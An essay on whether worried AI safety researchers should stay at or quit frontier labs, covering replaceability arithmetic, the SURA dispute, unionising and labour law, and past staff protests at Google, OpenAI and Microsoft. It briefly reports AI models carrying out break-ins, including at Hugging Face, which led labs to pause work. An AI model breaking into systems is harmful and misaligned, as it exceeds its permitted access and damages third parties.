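Employees who consider resigning often hear that it would make no difference, because someone else would do the work. Halberstadt applies this argument to safety researchers. He says so many talented engineers want to work at Anthropic or Google DeepMind that a safety job one person turns down will go to someone equally able who does not care about human extinction. That person would concentrate on getting the current model released, whereas a worried researcher would choose problems that matter for more powerful systems.

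The argument depends on who fills the vacancy and what the departing researcher does next. The following scores are invented. Each is the good a researcher's safety work does in a year, minus the harm it does by helping the lab sell dangerous models.

| | Good | Harm | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worried researcher | 10 | 4 | +6 |
| Replacement | 5 | 4 | +1 |

If the worried researcher leaves for an ordinary software job, the world gets the replacement's +1 instead of +6, so staying is better. But if the researcher moves to an independent evaluator and does work worth +8 there, the total is +9, and leaving is better. Halberstadt accepts this and aims his advice at people whose alternative is a job unrelated to AI safety.

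The result is stranger if the safety work does more harm than good. If the harm rises to 12 for both people, the worried researcher's net effect is −2 and the replacement's is −7. Ignoring what the researcher could do in another job, they should still stay unless the chance that the lab fills the post is below about 29% (2 ÷ 7). By this argument, people should carry on with work they believe makes the world worse, because a less careful person would make it worse still.

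Philosophers have discussed the problem of replaceability since at least 1973, when Bernard Williams described George, an unemployed chemist who opposes chemical and biological weapons. A colleague offers him a job researching them and points out that if he refuses, someone more zealous will take it. On a simple count of consequences, George should accept. Williams thought this overlooked the special responsibility each of us has for our own actions, as opposed to other people's. On that view, replaceability could explain why a refusal achieves little, but it wouldn't give anyone a reason to take part.

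Halberstadt asks whether his argument would also justify working to make AI more capable, and admits that he has no clear-cut answer. He tentatively suggests that capabilities research is obviously bad while safety research is borderline, so the argument is only strong enough to justify safety research.

The calculation differs for capabilities research, because a replacement is not obviously more or less careful. Suppose a researcher adds 10 units a year of progress that they consider dangerous. How much of that progress would leaving prevent?

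| Who leaves | Chance that the lab fills each post with an equal | Progress prevented per person |
|---|---|---|
| One ordinary researcher | 95% | 0.5 units |
| One researcher who is hard to replace | 50% | 5 units |
| 100 ordinary researchers together | 60% | 4 units |
| One researcher, replaced from a rival that cannot refill the gap | 100% | None at this lab, 10 units across the industry |

The first row is the usual argument about replaceability, and even there quitting prevents something. Replaceability reduces the benefit of quitting, but quitting is harmful only if the replacement would do more damage. The third row shows why advice that is right for each person can be wrong for the group. Each of the 100 would correctly calculate that quitting alone prevents 0.5 units, but if they all quit, they exhaust the supply of good candidates and prevent 400.

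When researchers are scarce, a lab that loses one fills the vacancy by hiring from another lab, which then has a vacancy to fill. The industry ends up one person short if the original researcher leaves it altogether, but not if they move to another lab, as Jan Leike did.

Participants in the debate disagree about how scarce good candidates are. RationalElf, a commenter on Halberstadt's post, replied that safety jobs at the top labs sometimes go unfilled or go to noticeably weaker candidates. RationalElf also thought that evaluators such as METR probably reduce the risk more per person than most labs' safety teams, and said that most members of those teams don't speak out loudly anyway. Halberstadt answered that, because the labs pay so well, applicants have little reason to expect to be much better than the next person in line. He may be right about typical applicants, but his argument is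 weakest for people like Jeff Dean and Noam Shazeer, whose refusal would matter most.

### Influence from inside

People who stay may also be able to change the company's course. Demis Hassabis made this case for executives who keep a say in decisions, and Halberstadt makes it for ordinary staff. Halberstadt adds that resigning, especially in coordination with colleagues, affects the employer and the public more than turning down a job nobody knew you could have had.

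One version of the plan is to stay quiet for years and raise the alarm at the critical moment. *Several promising software engineers have asked me*, an essay on whether to work at a frontier lab, is sympathetic to this but gives three reasons for doubt. First, labs will probably restrict their most sensitive information to senior people, especially as the stakes rise, so a junior engineer may never see the warning sign. Second, an employee can raise the alarm only once. Third, the warning sign has to be clear enough for outsiders to understand. The Hugging Face episode gives some support to the last two doubts, since OpenAI did not act in time on what one of its own teams had noticed.

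People can also change while they wait. The campaigner Holly Elmore argues in *Selling out to AI companies is bad. Period. You will be corrupted* that employees who expect to influence a lab are deluded and should quit. She offers more a warning than a proof, and nobody has measured how far working at a lab changes what people believe about AI risk. But the change she describes is plausible, because an employee with $44 million in shares, friends on the team and several years invested has many reasons to find the next compromise acceptable. Evan Hubinger's public estimate of the danger shows that some people stay for years without losing their fear, but not whether the fear still affects what they are willing to build.

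Critics of staying also argue that safety staff lend a lab respectability and make its products easier to release. As Halberstadt summarises their view, a company can't deploy a model until it is aligned well enough, so researchers who improve today's methods speed the company up. If those methods then fail on superintelligence, the researchers will have helped the lab reach the dangerous stage sooner. They may also have prevented a smaller accident that could have persuaded governments to act. Others reply that today's methods might carry over, or at least make one or two further generations of AI safe enough to help with the research. Neither side can settle this yet because it depends on how alignment works in systems nobody has built.

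### The quarrel over quitting, November 2026

The blogger Scott Alexander began a public dispute over these arguments when he attacked a position he called SURA, short for "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness". The position, as quoted in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (Mowshowitz, 2026), holds that companies worried about AI should stop building it even if their rivals continue. It also holds that worried employees should quit, whether they work on safety or capabilities and even if their company is much better than its competitors, and that countries that share the worry should restrict AI on their own.

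Alexander's first choice is a global pause, which he calls Plan A. He thinks it probably won't happen, and that humanity's best chance would then be Plan C, in which the more careful companies stay ahead and use their lead to make AI safe. He argues that if the worried employees have all quit by then, those companies will no longer be careful.

The disagreement can be put in numbers, again invented. Say a global pause has a 10% chance of happening and gives a 90% chance of a good outcome, while Plan C gives 50%. The overall chance of a good outcome is

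0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.50 = 54%

If a wave of resignations raises the chance of a pause to 12% but removes careful people from the labs, so that Plan C's chance falls to 48%, the total drops to about 53%. If Plan C's chance falls only to 49.5%, the total rises slightly above 54%. The resignations do harm if they reduce Plan C's chance by more than about 0.9 percentage points. Mowshowitz considers this Alexander's strongest point because, when a pause is unlikely, even slight damage to the fallback plan can outweigh a gain in the chance of a pause.

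Mowshowitz doubts the damage, however. He thinks extreme forms of SURA could hurt Plan C but reasonable ones probably help it too, though he admits the direction is unclear. He also thinks resignations obviously work to raise the alarm. There is some evidence for this. *Anthropic Researcher’s Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a surge of public attention to AI risk in the days after Coxon resigned, which grew further when the labs' own chief executives called for a slowdown. But one resignation that drew an enormous audience is not a reliable guide to later ones, which might go unnoticed.

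*A frontier AI company should shut down* makes the same point about whole companies. People who say "someone else will build it" overlook what governments would conclude if a firm worth hundreds of billions of dollars closed because it thought its product might kill everyone. Likewise, people who argue that a departing employee is replaceable count the work that person would have done but not what others learn from the departure.

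Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, attacked Plan C on moral grounds in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026). He borrowed a test from Alexander's earlier writing, which is to prefer methods that work better for people who are right than for people who are wrong. Honest argument passes because good evidence favours the truth, but racing to build powerful AI fails because it works just as well for anyone who believes they are the good side, as most people in a conflict do. Buterin claimed only medium confidence in his view.

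Alexander replied that he also wanted a bargain everyone could accept, and disagreed only about what to do when bargaining fails. In a passage reprinted in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026), he compares SURA to asking good people to desert the Ukrainian army because war is evil, or asking one country to give up its nuclear weapons while its enemies keep theirs. Pace thought these comparisons left out the main feature of the case. In one of Pace's own analogies, a safety company starts building a doomsday device because a rival is building one and the safety company's staff are more upstanding. Pace asks whether an employee should stay, or quit and condemn both companies.

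Much of the dispute is about whether the careful company's product is itself a threat to everyone. That question does not arise in Alexander's comparison with Ukraine, because a Ukrainian victory would not destroy the country. If a leading lab can use the time it gains to make superintelligence safe, Alexander's comparisons are fair and the lab's best people should stay. If it cannot, it matters little which company builds superintelligence first. An employee who is unsure will have to judge how likely the lab is to succeed, and insiders know more about that than the bloggers do.

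Irving (2026), an AI safety researcher, objected in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* that Alexander had argued against a weak version of the opposing view. Irving described a company that stops its capabilities research, defines the pause in its own terms, and resumes if nobody follows. It would move its researchers to alignment and products rather than dismiss them. Such a pause keeps careful people at the lab, so it avoids most of the damage to Plan C. It also gives employees something to ask for while they still work there.

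### Organising instead of leaving

*What if AI safety employees unionised* points out that resigning removes all of an employee's bargaining power with the former employer, and that few people would give up unvested equity to do it. Employees who threaten to stop work together, but intend to come back, can repeat the threat. A joint threat also suits the situation in the third row of the capabilities table, where 100 people achieve together what none of them could achieve alone.

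Organising in the industry has usually started with working conditions. Sum and colleagues interviewed 44 organisers from 28 American workplaces, including engineers, customer support staff and logistics workers. Their reasons for unionising included layoffs and the wish for better pay, and the obstacles included isolation from colleagues and employers' campaigns against unions. The researchers recruited partly through an activist group's chat channel and a conference for organisers. Three of the four researchers had been heavily involved in union campaigns, and the team withheld some results that employers could use against unions. The study is therefore a good guide to how committed organisers think, but it offers little evidence about colleagues who declined to join. It also cites research in which taking part in ethical activism strongly predicted taking part in labour organising, so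 people who protest about a contract may come away knowing how to build a union.

*Could unions be an underrated driver for AI safety policy?* argues that giving workers a say should make it less likely that profit overrides safety, but a commenter there objects that workers may care no more about safety than management does. The conduct of OpenAI's staff in November 2023 gives the objection some support. A commenter on *Unions for AI safety?* adds that workers commonly act over dangers to themselves and much less often over harms to outsiders, such as pollution, and that companies might respond by screening out applicants who seem likely to slow them down. Extinction would kill the workers too, but managers face the same danger and it has not made them stop.

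In the United States, the National Labor Relations Act of 1935 protects most private-sector employees who act together over pay and working conditions, even if they have no union. In 1962 the Supreme Court upheld the reinstatement of seven machinists whose employer had dismissed them for walking out of a freezing workshop. Lab employees have fairly strong legal protection if they jointly protest against an unfair dismissal or a contract that bars them from discussing their working conditions.

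Employees have much weaker legal protection when they protest about their company's product than when they protest about their working conditions. In a 1953 case, technicians in a dispute with a television station handed out leaflets that attacked the quality of its broadcasts but didn't mention the dispute. The Supreme Court allowed the station to dismiss them for disloyalty. Researchers who announce that their company's new model is dangerous seem closer to the technicians' position, unless they can connect the danger to their own working conditions. Whistleblower laws such as California's SB 53 may separately protect reports to the authorities, but that right is narrower.

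The 1935 Act also excludes supervisors, and the courts exclude managers who make company policy. A scientist who leads a team and can hire or discipline its members may therefore have no protection. Employees with the most leverage often have the least legal protection, though they can also find another job most easily.

A union in the United States normally has to win a majority in an election run by the National Labor Relations Board at each workplace before it can bargain for everyone there. The Alphabet Workers Union at Google's parent company is a minority union, so employees can join it but it cannot negotiate a collective agreement. Employers have to bargain even with a majority union only over wages, hours and working conditions. The company generally decides what to build and whom to sell it to, and DeepMind makes a similar argument in London. A union could still press for terms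 that make refusal safer, such as a rule against dismissal without good cause or a right to move off a project without losing pay. Those terms count as working conditions, and they would have helped several of the people in this history more than a vote on strategy.

Employees can strike, but since 1938 the Supreme Court has allowed companies to hire permanent replacements for people who strike over pay or conditions. A company could credibly threaten to replace an ordinary software engineer, but not the hundred or so people who know how to train a frontier model, at least until AI systems can do more of their work. Jacobin's *Tech Workers’ Leverage Over Employers Is Shifting* (2026), an interview with the organising researcher JS Tan, reports that technology workers have already lost much of their power over employers, especially because of AI, and can find new sources of power only by organising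 at work.

The same pressures may be making unions more attractive. KQED's *Tech Workers Have Long Resisted Unions* names AI and the federal immigration agency ICE as new reasons for Silicon Valley's white-collar staff to join one. But organising has become legally riskier. The labour board has a Republican majority and recently regained the quorum it needs to decide cases, so it may reconsider several precedents that favour workers. OnLabor's *Stanford RAs Withdraw Their Union Petition Amid Threat to Columbia* reports that a group of student workers at Stanford University withdrew their petition while the 2016 decision that lets students employed by private universities bargain collectively was under threat. Organisers at an AI lab would have to weigh a similar risk before bringing a test case on whether staff can lawfully protest against what they are building.

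## When staff pressure has changed a company's decision, and when it has not

Staff protests at AI companies have had very uneven results. The table compares the eight episodes as they stood in December 2026. Three have two rows each, because staff made two demands or two companies responded differently.

| Episode | Demand | Who made it | Response | Did it last? | Evidence that staff caused it |
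|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google and Maven, 2018 | Cancel the contract and never build warfare technology | More than 4,000 staff, about 5% of the total; about a dozen resigned | Google let the contract lapse and ruled out AI for weapons | The weapons ban lasted until February 2025 | Strong, though the press helped |
| OpenAI, November 2023 | Reinstate Altman and replace the board | 747 of 770 staff, including most leaders | The board gave way within two days | Yes | Very strong |
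| OpenAI, 2024: safety research | More computing power and higher priority | Two team leaders, who resigned, and several other researchers | No known increase | Nothing to last | No sign of influence |
| OpenAI, 2024: exit contracts | Freedom to criticise the company | A few former researchers | OpenAI dropped the threat to equity and released most leavers | Yes, as far as is known | Strong, though the press helped |
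| Anthropic's founding, 2020–21 | Leaders who could be trusted with AI | Seven people, several of them senior | OpenAI carried on, and the leavers became its rivals | Anthropic lasted, but its promise to halt training did not | No sign of influence on OpenAI |
| Anthropic and the Pentagon, 2026 | Keep two red lines | The founders; no known staff petition | Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms | Yes | Weak |
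| OpenAI and the Pentagon, 2026 | Keep the same red lines | Hundreds of staff, in a letter shared with Google's | OpenAI signed, then added limits on surveillance | Yes, as far as is known | Moderate, since customers also objected |
| Google and the Pentagon, 2026 | Keep the red lines; later, refuse all classified work | About 250 staff, then more than 600, including over 20 directors and vice presidents | Google signed | Nothing to last | No sign of influence |
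| Calls for a slowdown, 2026 | Government help to develop ways of slowing AI | 1,324 staff, including a chief executive | Labs paused some work for weeks | No | Weak, since break-ins by AI models explain the pauses |
| OpenAI, 2026: political spending | Stop opposing AI regulation | An unknown number of staff, including researchers | Brockman held back $25 million, and OpenAI backed stronger bills | So far | Moderate |
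| OpenAI, 2026: dismissals | Clear rules on talking to outside evaluators | Three dismissed researchers | OpenAI agreed in principle | Too early to tell | None yet |

### What the successes had in common

Most of the lasting concessions required little sacrifice. OpenAI lost no customer by rewriting its exit contracts, the Pentagon was willing to accept the surveillance clauses, and Brockman kept his own money. Google gave up more in 2018, but it only had to let a small contract expire. No protest in the table led a company to abandon a frontier model.

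OpenAI's directors made a far larger concession in November 2023, when nearly all the staff could credibly threaten to leave. No group of employees has yet applied comparable pressure to demand more caution.

A demand is also more likely to succeed if some of the company's leaders already agree with it. But leaders who agree might have acted without a protest, so it is hard to tell from these successes how much influence staff have. Anthropic would probably have refused the Pentagon's terms whatever its employees did. Staff probably make the most difference when leaders are divided or undecided, as Google's were about military AI in 2018.

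Government threats can make even a small concession to staff risky for a company. Google seems to have faced no such threat when it let its Maven contract lapse. By the time it signed its classified contract in 2026, it had seen the Pentagon try to cut Anthropic off from other business. Firmly committed leaders can still refuse, as Anthropic's did while facing such a threat directly.

Staff pressure can succeed even when rivals are working with the same customer, as it did at Google in 2018, when Microsoft and Amazon were also working with the Pentagon. Managers often argue that refusing is pointless because rivals have already agreed, and by May 2026, according to Nolan, OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon had accepted terms similar to Google's. Rivals' decisions matter more to what happens after a refusal than to whether a company refuses, because they determine whether the customer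 can buy the same thing elsewhere.

The best evidence that publicity matters comes from comparing OpenAI and Google in 2026. Both accepted the Pentagon's general terms, two months apart, and staff at both companies objected. OpenAI's deal led to a customer boycott and heavy press coverage, and the company reopened it within days. Google's deal got much less attention, even inside the company, and there is no sign that the company reopened it. A DeepMind researcher told Nolan that Google seemed to hope people had "moved on". The comparison is imperfect because Altman had backed Anthropic's red lines before signing, so critics could accuse him of going back on his word, while Google had stayed silent.

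In the simple model of leverage, a few researchers who are very hard to replace can have more influence than hundreds of engineers, but there is little evidence from real cases to test this. Jan Leike made his complaint public after resigning, and nobody has shown that Jeff Dean threatened to leave over the Pentagon contract. The closest example is OpenAI's early plan to have governments compete for its technology, which executives dropped after several employees talked about quitting. No group of leading researchers is known to have threatened to leave a lab unless it held back a model, so nobody knows how a lab would respond.

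Pi and colleagues studied 43 disputes over AI systems, many of which were started by people outside the companies. In these disputes, campaigners did best when the harm had already happened, someone was clearly responsible and the institution had an easy alternative. Four disputes that met all three conditions ended in the year they began, including one over the algorithm that graded British school-leavers in 2020. An open letter calling for a pause in AI development achieved little despite wide publicity, because the harm lay in the future and the demand threatened the whole industry's plans.

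This difference may help explain what happened in the summer of 2026. OpenAI paused some training because the break-in at Hugging Face had already happened and its models were clearly responsible. *Pacing the Frontier* warned about something that had not happened yet, and no common slowdown followed. Most warnings about advanced AI also concern things that have not happened yet. For such cases, Pi and colleagues suggest that campaigners gather evidence and win procedural safeguards, such as access to records, before demanding that anyone withdraw a system.

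### Too few cases to separate the causes

The eight episodes can cover at most eight of the 64 possible combinations of six conditions, each present or absent. Several of the conditions also changed together. Between Google's decisions in 2018 and 2026, the Pentagon punished a supplier, rivals signed similar contracts, Google's leaders came to favour defence work and the job market weakened. Google had also closed many of the channels that staff once used to organise. Any one of these changes could have been enough to defeat the second protest.

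The state's threat and the rivals' agreements are especially hard to separate, because both resulted from the Pentagon's campaign for "any lawful use" terms. Management's sympathy for a concession is also hard to separate from how much the company would give up by making it, since executives find it easier to agree with a demand that requires little of them.

Earlier cases also affect later ones. Google's managers and Pentagon officials both learned from Maven. A tactic that worked once may fail the next time because the employer is ready for it.

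### Disputes that never become public

A researcher who quietly moves to another project leaves no public record, and neither does a manager who drops an idea because the team would hate it. Outsiders mostly hear about disputes that staff and managers could not settle in private, and these are probably the hardest to win.

Public cases give little information about how often staff objections succeed overall. Suppose staff at the labs raise 100 serious objections, 20 become public, and the companies give way in five of those. Outsiders would see a success rate of 25%, but they wouldn't know the outcomes of the other 80.

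| | Quiet successes | Quiet failures | Public successes | Public failures | True success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Managers usually listen | 40 | 40 | 5 | 15 | 45% |
| Managers seldom listen | 10 | 70 | 5 | 15 | 15% |

Journalists have uncovered a few successes that began quietly. The talk of quitting over OpenAI's plan to court governments came out years later, and Brockman's message about his donation stayed private for more than three months. There are probably others. Quiet failures may be even more likely to stay hidden, because people have more reason to tell a reporter about a victory or a scandal than about a doubt they raised once and then dropped. Pi and colleagues acknowledge a similar weakness in their research, which relies on public sources.

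### Microsoft and the Israeli military, 2025

In September 2025 Microsoft cut off some cloud and AI services to a unit of the Israeli military, after press investigations and a long staff campaign. The dispute resembles those at Google, so we can use it to check whether the pattern holds at another company.

In February 2025, the Associated Press (AP) reported that Israel's military was using Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform, to compile information gathered through mass surveillance. According to a later AP report, carried by SecurityWeek as *Microsoft Reduces Israel’s Access to Cloud and AI Products*, the military checked this intelligence against its own AI systems for targeting airstrikes. In April, two employees interrupted Microsoft's 50th-anniversary event in protest (Fortune, 2025), and Microsoft dismissed them. In May, Microsoft (2025) announced that it had interviewed dozens of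 employees and found "no evidence to date" that anyone had used its technology to target or harm people in Gaza.

On 6 August the Guardian and two partner publications reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit, was collecting millions of Palestinian phone calls a day and storing data from them in Microsoft's European data centres. Nine days later Microsoft announced a second review, by an outside law firm. Protesters camped at the company's headquarters that month and held a sit-in at the office of its president, Brad Smith. Microsoft fired four employees who had protested on its property, including two from the sit-in, according to The National's *Microsoft fires four workers after protests against its ties to Israel* (2025).

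On 25 September Brad Smith told staff in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had found evidence supporting parts of the Guardian's report and had disabled the services involved. He thanked the newspaper, whose sources had information Microsoft could not see because it does not look at its customers' data. He acknowledged that many employees cared about the issue but did not mention the protests.

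The Guardian's investigation was probably decisive. Microsoft had faced staff protests for months without changing anything, but it ordered a new review within days of the article. *Microsoft Terminates Elite Israeli Intelligence Unit's Access to AI and Storage Services*, an In These Times article sympathetic to the campaign, also concludes that the change "would not have happened" without the reporting.

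However, new information is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because AP had already reported in February that Azure held the results of mass surveillance. The Guardian gave more detail, and by August the protests had made the subject harder for Microsoft to ignore. Employees may also have helped the press directly, since AP's investigation drew on internal Microsoft data. That data presumably came from an insider, though the source is not publicly known.

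The campaign won much less than it asked for. Hossam Nasr, an organiser whom Microsoft had dismissed, called the decision a "significant and unprecedented win" but told AP that the "vast majority" of the company's contract with the Israeli military remained. An Israeli security official told AP that the military would lose no operational capability. Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* notes press reports that the military planned to move the data to a competitor's cloud. Another company had similarly taken over Google's work on Maven.

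Microsoft also gave staff a new way to report concerns about how customers use its technology, anonymously if they wished, and began changing how it reviews national security work before signing contracts. In May 2026 the digital rights group EFF, Amnesty International and three other organisations urged it to go further. Soon afterwards the press reported that Microsoft had dismissed the head of its Israeli business. A year after the sit-in, Nasr said in KIRO 7's *One year after protest, organizers say Microsoft still needs to cut ties* (2026) that the result proved "direct action works". As an organiser, Nasr has a reason to say so, and Microsoft had dismissed people for direct action while it was reviewing the contract.

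The outcome fits the pattern in the earlier cases. Microsoft granted the part of the demand that its terms of service already supported, since they prohibit mass surveillance of civilians. Granting it cost the company little, and the Israeli government is not known to have threatened the company. Microsoft refused the larger demand to stop working for the Israeli military.

Google kept its own cloud contract with Israel, Project Nimbus, despite similar protests. Pi and colleagues report that the Nimbus contract bars Google from withdrawing its services, whereas Microsoft only had to enforce its standard terms. So it also matters whether a company can still get out of a deal. If it can't, staff have to object before it signs, which is difficult if they don't know about the negotiations.

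One more case that fits the pattern supports it only weakly, because with this many conditions almost any outcome can be explained afterwards. Predicting an outcome is a harder test. In November 2026, more than 550 Google employees signed a petition asking the company to let schools use its search engine without AI (Carrillo and Schmitz, 2026, *Google employees protest AI in schools policy*). Parents and teachers made the same request at protests outside Google offices in six cities. The change looks fairly inexpensive, some of Google's own users want it, and no government is known to be threatening the company over it. If the pattern is right, Google should eventually agree.

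### Are employees losing their leverage?

JS Tan and Clarissa Redwine, who spent years trying to unionise the technology industry, think the balance of power shifted in about 2022. Before then, Tan told Jacobin, employers offered perks and freedom, and often lived up to their employees' progressive values, because unhappy engineers could easily find other jobs. Then interest rates rose, which made companies less willing to spend on staff, and executives began to see employee activism as a problem. Tan says they aimed layoffs at diversity staff, AI ethics teams and content moderators to "reset the balance of power". Redwine thinks organising reached its lowest point in 2024 and early 2025.

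The timing fits events at Google, which dismissed the Nimbus protesters in April 2024 and dropped its weapons pledge the following February. But Tan and Redwine are campaigners, and companies may have cut those teams mainly to save money or to please a new government. Staff have also continued to win concessions since 2022, including the changes to OpenAI's exit contracts and its Pentagon agreement. The companies gave up little in making those concessions, so they show only that employees have kept some leverage.

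Tan also doubts that strikes would hurt a technology company much. In an earlier version of the interview, Eric Blanc's *How Can Tech Workers Defeat the Oligarchy?* (2026), he points out that many technology workers are building future products, so stopping work does not reduce current profits. Technology staff at the New York Times went on strike on the day of a presidential election, with strong support from members, and nothing major broke.

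This argument is weaker for a frontier lab, because investors value it largely for models it has not built yet. When OpenAI's staff threatened to leave in 2023, the sale of employees' shares was in doubt within days, although ChatGPT was still running. A strike by researchers could reduce a lab's value at once if investors believed it would delay the next model. A strike that everyone expected to be short might have little effect.

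Automation could weaken employees' influence more than layoffs have. Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September, and each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024, according to an Infobae report on the company's October 2026 securities filing. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February.

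Anthropic's engineers increasingly direct and review the model's work, and a 45-fold increase in code does not mean an equal increase in useful work, so these figures do not show that the company could dismiss nine engineers in ten. But automation does raise the number of people who have to refuse before a project stops. Suppose a company has 100 engineers and needs 50 of them to keep a product running. If 51 refuse, the product stops. If AI then lets each engineer do five times as much, the company needs only ten, and 91 would have to refuse.

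OpenAI's staff reached that level of agreement in 2023, but the Maven petition fell far short of it. Automation weakens small refusals even more. In 2018 nine Google engineers delayed a security feature by declining to build it, and today one willing colleague with a good coding model might be able to replace them. Automation could also make some engineers harder to replace, if they are the only people who understand the systems that the AI agents are working on.

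Fewer jobs elsewhere would make dissent riskier too. Jacobin's *The Bosses’ Oldest Dream* (2026) cites payroll data analysed by Stanford economists, in which employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the fields most exposed to AI fell by 16% in just over a year. The data cover many occupations besides software, and a researcher at a frontier lab has far better prospects than most graduates, but a junior engineer thinking of resigning would still have reason to worry.

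Some employers have found that they cut too many jobs. *AI rebounding* (Hong, 2026) reports that nearly 20% of American workers replaced by AI were being asked to return, and that they were demanding higher pay, job security and openness about AI. But *Employers are quietly rehiring the people AI replaced* (Stan, 2026) reports that the research firm Forrester, which found that 55% of employers regretted cutting jobs for AI, expected them to reverse about half of those layoffs by hiring abroad or at lower wages. Workers who return on lower pay have not gained much bargaining power.

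Job insecurity can also lead people to organise. Sum and colleagues link the recent growth of unions in technology to workers' increasingly precarious jobs, and Redwine sees new campaigns forming, mostly over AI. Employees may therefore be protesting more just as each becomes easier to replace. Redwine considers the big cloud companies a critical chokepoint because the rest of the AI industry depends on them, but thinks winning union recognition at companies so large could take a decade or more.

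Labs still compete fiercely, however, for the few researchers at the top of the field. For example, Pichai tried hard to keep Dean at Google in August 2026. Leverage seems to be moving from the thousands of employees who sign petitions to this much smaller group, many of whom are executives, own a great deal of equity or want to start companies.

Even the best researchers may lose their leverage if AI models take over directing research. Anthropic's 26% estimate is not a reliable basis for predicting when that might happen, because it relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models and reflects only a few months of growth. Until then, a lab that lost its best researchers could fall behind its rivals.
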